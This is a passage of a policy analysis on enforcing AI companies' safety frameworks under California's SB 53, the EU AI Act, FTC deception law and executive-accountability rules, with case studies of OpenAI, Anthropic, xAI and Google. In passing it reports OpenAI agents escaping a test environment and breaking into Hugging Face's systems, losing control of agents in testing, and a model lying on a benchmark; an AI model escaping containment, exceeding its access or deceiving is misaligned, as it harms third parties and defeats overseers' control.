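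The reporting duty is less clear. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the legal research institute LawAI argues that the duty's scope depends on the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Act defines such an incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so an alarming event that caused no such harm may not count. LawAI points out that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks the legal uncertainty may partly explain this.

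#### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains in more detail how providers can meet their duties. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework, give it to the AI Office, and report to the office on each covered model before putting it on the market. Much of this goes to the regulator in confidence, whereas SB 53 relies more on what the company tells the public.

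The Code is not law, and breaking it is not in itself an offence. Until a formal European standard is available, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Following the Code is useful evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find a breach of the Act. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Meta, for example, refused to sign in 2025 and remained subject to the Act.

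#### The Commission's powers

The Commission gained its full enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then call on the provider to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

The European Commission can fine a provider for breaking its duties under the EU AI Act, refusing access or supplying misleading information in answer to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

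A fine requires intention or negligence. If the bug in Tern's test software was an error that careful people could have made, the Commission could have the filters fixed but should not be able to fine the company for the error. This rule is more lenient than SB 53 toward a developer whose honest mistake breaks its framework, but much stricter toward a careless one.

### How deception law could reach a voluntary promise

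Some safety promises fall outside the framework laws. If OpenAI broke a promise that appeared only in its older Preparedness Framework, it could argue that it had complied with the separate framework it keeps for SB 53. The White House accord is also outside these laws. President Trump called it "morally" binding, according to *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), an ABC News report carried by The Pulse of NH.

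Consumer-protection law could still apply. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, bans unfair or deceptive acts in commerce. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

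The FTC has often used this law against companies that broke their own privacy promises. Snapchat, for example, told users that their messages would disappear after a few seconds, but recipients had several simple ways to keep them. Although no statute required the messages to disappear, the FTC charged the company with deceiving its users. In 2014 the company settled, agreeing to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices and to accept outside monitoring of its privacy programme for 20 years.

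A promise about AI safety could work the same way. Suppose Tern's developer tells customers that an outside laboratory tests every model before release, but no laboratory has tested Tern. That is a false statement about what the company does, and a hospital might well have chosen Tern because of it.

A promise about future conduct is harder to challenge as deceptive. If a developer promises to pause training when a model becomes too dangerous and later drops the promise openly, the FTC would probably need to show that the company never meant to keep it or kept advertising it after abandoning it. A clear announcement of the change, like the one Anthropic made when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, makes it harder to prove that the company deceived customers, at least those who signed up afterwards.

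Deception law protects consumers, but the victims of a biological attack might never have used the AI product involved or read anything its developer wrote. Even a false statement about a biological threshold might not be material to consumers, since someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may not care how its developer defines that threshold. The FTC could instead call weak safeguards unfair if they cause, or are likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Unfairness fits the danger better, but the agency would have to judge the safeguards themselves, while in a deception case it can often just compare what the company said with what it did.

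A first offence can also have mild consequences. In an ordinary deception case under Section 5, the FTC usually obtains an order against the company and can seek civil penalties if the company later breaks it. Facebook agreed to an order about its privacy practices in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order. An AI developer that settled a first case over a safety promise might pay nothing, but a later breach of the order could cost it far more than the penalties SB 53 allows.

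### The FTC inquiry and other enforcement

On 30 September 2026 a senior official confirmed that the FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. The official told ABC News that the industry-wide inquiry covers alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* adds that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, began the inquiry before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Safety incidents have since become a large part of the inquiry.

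In mid-October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, citing a report by Axios, says that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds marketing materials and says that the agency plans to question top executives. Requesting both marketing materials and safety documents makes sense for a deception case, because the FTC could compare what a company told its customers about its safeguards with what its staff wrote internally. NDTV Profit also expects the agency to examine METR.

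A subpoena requests evidence and does not mean that a company has broken the law. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that, at the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations or what action it might take. It is hard to predict how far Ferguson will take the inquiry, because he also sits on the White House's new AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulation.

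State attorneys general can act on their own. Eight of them sued OpenAI the day before news of the subpoenas, claiming that it had violated consumer-protection laws, according to Engadget. Many states allow civil penalties for a first violation of those laws, which gives their attorneys general an advantage over the FTC. Of the three state frontier laws, SB 53 is the only one an attorney general could use in 2026, because the New York and Illinois laws cannot support a case until 2027 at the earliest.

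## Following a framework and having a good enough one

To win a case against a developer for not following its framework, California's Attorney General has to show what the developer promised and that it did something else. SB 53 gives the state much less power over whether the promise was strong enough to protect anyone.

Compliance means that the developer did what it promised in its framework. Adequacy means that following the framework would keep the risk acceptably low. A developer can comply with an inadequate framework or violate an adequate one.

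Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have trained models that are equally good at biology and have similar users. In its framework, Alder promises to test its filters before each release and to "take the results into account". It runs the test and finds that the filters stop 60 percent of dangerous requests. The executives discuss the figure for an afternoon and release the model. Birch promises that its filters will stop at least 99 percent of dangerous requests and that an outside team will attack them for three weeks. The team leaves after two weeks, the filters stop 98 percent, and Birch releases its model anyway.

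Alder has kept its promise. Birch has broken two promises and could owe California up to $2 million. But out of every thousand dangerous requests, Alder's model answers 400 and Birch's answers 20. Only an officer at Alder could truthfully sign a statement of full compliance, so a customer who relied on that statement would choose the more dangerous model.

Birch's breach still matters because a 99 percent rule protects people only if the company follows it. Executives who waive it at 98 percent may waive it at 90 the next time a competitor is about to launch. Checking compliance helps outsiders judge how well a written framework predicts what the company will do, but they need another way to find out whether the framework is any good.

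### Giving the two judgements to different examiners

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, proposes that different bodies make the two judgements. Its August 2026 blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, covers developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for their frameworks. "Compliance assurance" would check whether a developer follows its framework, and "adequacy assurance" would check whether the framework meets the federal standards.

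At first, government examiners would do both jobs. One group would test the models, and another would inspect the company's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve keeps standing teams to supervise the largest banks. ARI wants both because each group can catch problems the other misses. Testers can find that a model crossed a threshold and the company did nothing, and inspectors can find that the company never ran a test.

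Government-accredited private examiners could later take over much of the compliance work. At first, the government and a private body chosen by the developer would each examine the developer in every area of risk. Once the market matured, the government could assign a second private body to replace its own examiner. It would still do some of the examinations itself, to keep its staff competent and to check the private examiners' results.

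ARI would never delegate the judgement of whether a framework is adequate. It argues that this is a public policy decision because it also shapes the next set of standards. But a private examiner can assess compliance, because that is "a technical determination made against a fixed and published standard".

That description fits Birch, because it takes no judgment to see that 98 is less than 99. It fits less well when a company has promised "appropriate" safeguards, because an examiner who decides what counts as appropriate also decides how strict the standard is. ARI partly allows for this by having the government settle disagreements between examiners and impose every penalty.

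ARI's adequacy test is also narrower than the definition above. It compares a framework with the federal minimum, which is much easier than working out whether the framework keeps the risk acceptably low. The regulator that writes the minimum has to answer that harder question.

### How the real frameworks score

No such federal minimum exists yet, so anyone who wants to judge the real frameworks has to choose a benchmark. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) based theirs on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Working at the non-profit SaferAI, they scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria and gave quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement for each of the 780 scores.

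Their ideal framework starts with a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. The company then chooses measurable signs of danger and of protection and links them. For example, if an AI model scores above a certain level on a biology test, its filters must stop a certain share of dangerous requests. The company should use a model of how harm could happen to explain why that share keeps the risk within its tolerance. If it cannot reach the required protection, it should pause.

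The companies fell far short of this ideal. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve for every criterion would score 54 percent, which the study calls the "peer ceiling".

| Part of the framework | What it covers | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks and modelling how they cause harm | 16% | 47% |
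| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Choosing safeguards and monitoring whether they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Deciding who makes decisions and who checks them | 20% | 75% |

The four parts seem to carry equal weight, since a plain average of their ceilings also comes to 54 percent.

A company could reach the peer ceiling, which is three times the median score, by copying promises that its competitors have already made. Companies could therefore improve even if it is unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power, and even if low scores are natural at this stage, as Stelling and colleagues accept they may be. The gap between the median and the ceiling is largest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries without waiting for new science.

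All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero on committing to look for unknown risks. For loss of control, they typically described research plans where the benchmark called for safeguards. Many also avoided firm commitments by using phrases such as "may consider", even for decisions as important as pausing development.

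These scores measure adequacy only on paper. The researchers assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they warn that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. A careful company with a short framework would score badly, while Birch would score well despite its broken promises. The scoring also involves judgement, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the benchmark. A low score is still informative, because if a company has not written down how much risk it accepts, outsiders cannot tell whether its safeguards are sufficient by its own standard.

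### Whether companies keep their promises

Scoring compliance from outside is harder because the evidence is mostly inside the company. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against the eight commitments that leading AI companies made to the Biden administration from July 2023. They used a detailed rubric for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half.

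The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The researchers could give credit only for what a company had disclosed, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security, so a zero doesn't mean that a company left its weights unprotected. The study is better evidence of how much the public can verify than of how many promises the companies broke.

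The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged breaches of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the group, describes a rule xAI published in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

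An exact number did not prevent a dispute, because xAI could still argue about which models it covered. Google had a similar argument with the Midas Project in February 2026. Google had promised new evaluations when an update brought "a material increase in performance", and then released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety tests and that they had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

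### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's best-known complaint concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity evaluations, which involved hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's High threshold for cybersecurity, but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High.

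The disagreement is about what the framework then required. For High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI's framework has a table with the risk in one column and the required safeguards in another, including protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without this protection.

OpenAI disputed the claim, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It acknowledged that its framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. The company's tests and experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

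The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column on risk, where OpenAI explains that a model with both abilities might get around the company's monitoring and undermine its control of other risks. The column on safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. OpenAI can reasonably argue that a safeguard against a danger is needed only where that danger exists, and another table in the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy. But someone checking what the company had promised to do would naturally read the column on safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

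Even OpenAI's reading required a judgment about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also seems to have applied different burdens of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated being unable to rule out the cybersecurity capability as sufficient, but accepted indirect evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy and so did not have to apply the additional safeguards.

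OpenAI therefore interpreted its own rule and judged whether the model met the condition it had read into that rule. An outside examiner might have agreed on both points, but as Gallagher points out, no independent body could settle the matter before the release.

#### What happened afterwards

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no fine or ruling over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. Other complaints followed this one.

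After the July attack on Hugging Face, critics asked whether the experimental models involved had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that it looked "awfully like" one of them had. Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that specification itself, so the rule lets it decide what would end the halt.

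In September the Midas Project alleged at least three breaches of SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This time the complaint was about OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, in which the company had promised to assess each new model for cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it a risk tier from one to three in each category. OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

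This complaint looks stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because less of it depends on interpretation. Anyone can search a system card for a risk tier. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. The Midas Project also says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. If so, the published evaluations leave out one of the four promised categories.

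The state has since acted, mainly over the attack. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the office was investigating the Hugging Face incident while monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. In November it sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, failed to comply with "its own internal policies" and lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The legal grounds are public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

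### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

OpenAI said it was explaining its rule rather than changing it, but Anthropic openly changed one of its own. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, ended the original commitment to pause whenever the safeguards were not ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version also introduced the regular Risk Reports, which give readers a fuller account of the company's reasoning, although the company now commits to less if its conclusions are unfavorable.

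To explain the reasons, Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". If Anthropic stopped and nobody else did, the danger from other companies' models would remain. This is partly an argument about adequacy, since a pause by one company might do little to reduce the total risk. A pause would still remove whatever risk Anthropic's own next model added. Every developer can make the same argument about its competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risk against one another's could all end up weakening their standards.

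Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less obvious reason. He said that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

Suppose Tern's safety lead knows that one finding will delay the launch by a year and the other will let the company launch on Monday. Even if she is honest, she may ask for one more test when the result is bad but not when it is good. Removing the automatic pause makes it easier for her to report the truth. Version 3.0 may therefore have made Anthropic's self-assessments more reliable while weakening the promise that depended on them. Anthropic could instead have kept the pause and let someone outside the company decide when a model had crossed the threshold.

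The change did not expose Anthropic to a penalty under SB 53, because the company had already put its legal commitments in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes that document as much thinner, because it sets risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows it, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow.

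### Can a company certify itself against rules it may rewrite?

Critics of self-certification can build a general argument from these cases:

1. A certificate is informative only if the company could have failed to earn it.
2. A developer writes its own standard, so it can choose one that it is sure to meet.
3. It can also rewrite the standard whenever it is about to fall short.
4. It has strong commercial reasons to do both.
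5. Therefore, a certificate that a developer followed its own framework is empty.

It is hard to disagree that a certificate nobody can fail is worthless, and Alder could hardly break its promise to take its test results into account. Karnofsky's account also confirms that the commercial pressure is real. In July 2024, well before version 3.0, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns.

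But developers do not always choose standards they are sure to meet. Anthropic reported four failures to follow its own policy in 2024, and xAI set a limit that its next model exceeded within a week. Companies may promise more than they have to in order to attract staff and customers, or because they believe in the promise. They could promise less now that a broken promise can lead to a fine, and Anthropic's thinner legal document suggests that this may already be happening.

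#### Publication

Publishing a framework limits what a company can gain by rewriting it, because a new version doesn't change what the old one required. If a company falsely certifies that it followed version 4 of its framework from January to June, publishing version 5 in July doesn't make the certificate true. The company can still lower the standard before a release and then truthfully certify that it complied, but anyone who kept the old version can see the change.

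However, someone has to compare the versions. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that without a change log, outsiders could not easily distinguish this from legitimate adaptation. Publication is also of little help when a company leaves the text unchanged but announces a new interpretation, as critics believe OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

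#### Required reasons

SB 53 requires a justification for each material change to a developer's framework. Critics can test that justification, and a false one could itself be a misleading statement. Anthropic's explanations for version 3.0 were useful in this way, and Karnofsky's remark about pressure is now some of the best evidence that a company should not be the only judge of its own models.

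Still, having to give a reason makes changing the framework more embarrassing but no more difficult, because the reason does not have to be a good one. "Our competitors are moving faster" would probably satisfy the law.

With both of these protections, a truthful certificate against a named, published version of the framework shows that the company did what it had publicly said it would do. This has some value to a customer or regulator who has read the framework, but hardly any to someone who sees only the word "compliant".

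#### A floor set by government

A federal minimum would limit the company's power to choose its own standard. Under ARI's blueprint, developers would still write their frameworks, but a regulator could reject Alder's framework for falling below the minimum, even if Alder had followed that framework faithfully. The regulator would update the minimum at fixed intervals, using developers' research and published commitments, government analysis, and independent studies. It could relax a technical requirement if safety science improved, but could not accept a smaller margin of safety than before.

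One objection is that legislators do not know enough to write the rules. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should lead. She accepts that policymakers should probably not write the technical standards, but denies that this leaves the job to the companies. In American accounting, a private body of experts, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a listed company cannot write the rules that its auditor applies.

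The comparison is limited because accountants had centuries of practice with bookkeeping before anyone set up that board, whereas AI developers still disagree about how to measure autonomy. A floor that can never fall could also preserve a mistake. If a required test turned out to be useless, the regulator would have to show that dropping it did not reduce the margin of safety, and there might be no agreed way to measure that margin. ARI's periodic reviews would help, as would the law's expiry after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

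The federal government has not moved in this direction. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirements for safety frameworks, according to Gallagher. Some of the pressure for stricter minimum requirements now comes from the industry. In August OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, saying that it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry" (Fortune, 2026). Its motives may be mixed, since tougher rules could also burden its smaller competitors. But the rules would partly address Kaplan's complaint, because a company loses less by keeping a promise when its competitors have to keep it too.

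## Senior officers: named responsibility, signatures and personal penalties

The fines in the state AI laws fall on the company, and a rich company may hardly notice them. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $16.96 billion (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Some legislators and critics have therefore tried to make the people who run these companies personally accountable.

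A rule can name an officer as responsible for safety, make an officer sign a statement about it, or punish an officer personally. Each of these measures, often grouped together as "executive accountability", can exist without the others. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 after rats got into a company warehouse. He had signed no statement about the warehouse, but he was guilty because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had failed to do so.

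### What naming, signing and punishing each add

Suppose Tern's developer promises in its framework that "the company" will protect model weights. If a thief copies them, the security team can blame the engineers for ignoring its advice, and the engineers can blame whoever refused them a budget. If the framework instead names the chief technology officer as responsible, she knows in advance that she will have to answer for a theft, so she has a reason to get the budget approved. Naming someone fails when that person lacks the power to do the job, as when a safety lead who cannot delay a launch has to answer for the chief executive's decision.

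A signature requirement makes the responsible officer state something that could be false. A chief technology officer might be responsible for security all year without ever telling anyone whether it works. If she has to sign a statement that the company kept its security promises from January to June, she must either find out whether it did or risk signing something false. But signing can become a routine in which her staff prepare the file and she signs it with little review.

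An executive whose bonus depends on a launch may gain by cutting a test short, while the shareholders pay any fine. A personal penalty makes that choice less attractive, unless the company or its insurer pays on her behalf. But prosecutors usually have to prove what she knew, so the penalty also gives her a reason to avoid learning bad news.

### Officers in AI rules

#### California's certificate under penalty of perjury

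An early draft of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have required developers to send a yearly certificate of compliance to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign it under penalty of perjury, which can carry a prison sentence. A later draft, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, kept the perjury clause and added a yearly independent audit from 2028.

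Opponents claimed that developers could go to prison for honest mistakes. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* names the start-up investor Y Combinator among those who promoted this claim. The claim was mostly wrong, because perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false, and an honest belief that the statement is true is a defence. But the state's penal code treats an unqualified statement by someone who does not know whether it is true as equivalent to a knowing lie. An officer who signed without checking anything might therefore have risked a perjury charge.

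Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, removed the perjury penalty and the new agency on 15 August 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed two weeks later. It still required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement, but the statement went to the Attorney General and was no longer under oath. The statement had to assess the risk that the developer's safety protocol would be insufficient even if followed, and describe how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed.

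That description might have been more useful than the oath, because if the statement later proved false, investigators would have known what the officer had read before signing, which is usually the hardest part to reconstruct. SB 53 requires neither the oath nor the signature.

#### New York's senior personnel

DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) explains that the version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 required each large developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance". The Act neither required those people to sign anything nor provided for fining them.

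The amendment of March 2026 dropped the clause. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists what the amending bill requires a framework to contain, and the item closest to the dropped clause is "internal governance practices". A developer could satisfy this by describing a committee. The amendment also requires developers to file a statement with New York's Department of Financial Services identifying the company and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners. The state may still not know which executive is responsible for the developer's safety.

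#### The European allocation of responsibility

A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agrees to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company handles the risk. Executives who run the relevant business, such as the head of research or the head of product, own the risk. At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors those owners, and must not also run the research or product work that creates the risk. The fourth responsibility is to give assurance that the process works. The Code also requires the company to give all these people enough staff, money and information.

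This arrangement addresses the problem of a safety lead without power better than New York's original clause did, because it gives part of the job to the people who control the launch. Its weakness is that nobody has to sign a statement that it worked, and the provider pays any fine under the AI Act.

#### Roles that developers created themselves

Developers have assigned responsibility to individuals without any law requiring it. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a post it gave to Jared Kaplan in October 2024. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the final decision to the chief executive "or a person designated by them". In its 2025 framework, xAI says it intends to appoint separate risk owners for areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

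Kaplan's appointment as Responsible Scaling Officer gave the role to someone with real power at Anthropic, but he was also a co-founder in charge of the science. Under the European Code, an executive who runs research could not also monitor the same risks. A less senior person would be more independent of the research but easier to overrule. Anthropic partly avoids the problem by requiring two people to approve, but the second is the chief executive.

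None of the American state laws on frontier AI lets a state fine an officer. Regulators can sometimes enforce older laws against individuals. After a data breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, the FTC issued an order in 2023 that bound both the company and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. If he later runs another business that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he must set up a security programme there. An order like this costs the officer no money, but it still binds him after he changes jobs, and neither an insurer nor his old employer can comply with it for him.

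### What finance has learned

#### Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose chief executives said they had not known about the fraud. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to each sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to bring important information to them, and must state that they have evaluated those controls and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

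Section 906 adds a shorter certificate with criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements can face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. The maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years if the officer does so wilfully.

The first big test of criminal penalties for false certification ended in the chief executive's acquittal. HealthSouth, a hospital company, had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. All five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty, including Weston Smith, who admitted to certifying a false report. Although the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had also signed, prosecutors still had to prove what he knew. He said that his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him of every charge. A judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, later ordered him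 to pay about $2.9 billion.

Research on listed companies in general is mixed on whether officers' sworn statements inform investors. In summer 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no unusual stock market reaction, which suggests that investors learned little from the oaths. But Chang and colleagues (2006) found that share prices rose for companies whose officers swore to the accounts.

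Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) studied how companies reached their profit targets before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. After 2002, companies manipulated their accounts less but made more changes to their operations to flatter their results, such as cutting spending that would have paid off later. The study can't separate the effect of the certificates from that of the rest of the Act or the shock of the scandals. Still, AI regulators have reason to worry that executives who must certify one activity will shift the risk to another. If officers had to certify only the tests run before release, for example, the company might do more of its risky work on internal models.

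#### New York's cybersecurity certificate

The closest precedent for certifying a safety framework is probably a New York regulation, 23 NYCRR 500.17, which covers banks, insurers and other companies regulated by the state's Department of Financial Services. Every April, each company must tell the department whether it materially complied with the state's cybersecurity rules in the previous year. Since a 2023 amendment, the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign this statement. They must have enough data and documents to support it, and the company must keep those records for five years.

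The amendment also added a second form for companies that did not comply. The same two officers sign this acknowledgement, which identifies the rules the company broke, describes how far it fell short and gives a timetable for fixing the problem. Before this change, a company with one serious gap had to either certify anyway or file nothing.

The department does act on false certificates. In 2021 National Securities Corporation, a broker, agreed to pay a $3 million penalty after several breaches. It had certified compliance for 2019 although it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication, a second check on people who log in. The company paid the penalty, not the officer who had signed the certificate. An inspector can easily see whether a second check exists, but it would be much harder to judge whether a model's safeguards are "appropriate".

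The same department will house New York's new office for frontier AI. Michael Borgia, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, told Cybersecurity Law Report that the department is "one of the most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators in the country". The office might use its rule-making power to copy the cybersecurity certificate, but a developer could challenge that in court by arguing that the legislature had dropped even the milder clause on senior personnel.

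#### The British Senior Managers Regime

After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame because responsibility inside banks was unclear. Since 2016, banks have had to give their regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities and a map of how the jobs fit together. The regulators must approve most of these managers before they start work.

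If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area, but only if she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped the idea before the regime began, so the regulators have to prove that the manager did not.

In 2018, for example, TSB, a bank with about five million customers, moved their accounts to a new computer system, and many could not use them properly for weeks. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety, also fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to check the supplier's confirmation that it was ready.

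Abarca had not lied, so a perjury clause would not have applied to him. An AI executive who accepts her own engineers' assurance that "the filters are ready" is in a similar position.

The regime's effect on behaviour is hard to measure. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, the great majority of firms reported a positive effect on individuals' conduct, but they were answering their own supervisor. Penalties have been rare. In 2025 the government proposed to halve the regime's burden because it considered the regime too costly to administer.

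### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic's listing brought it under Sarbanes-Oxley. The company confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC in June 2026, published it on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

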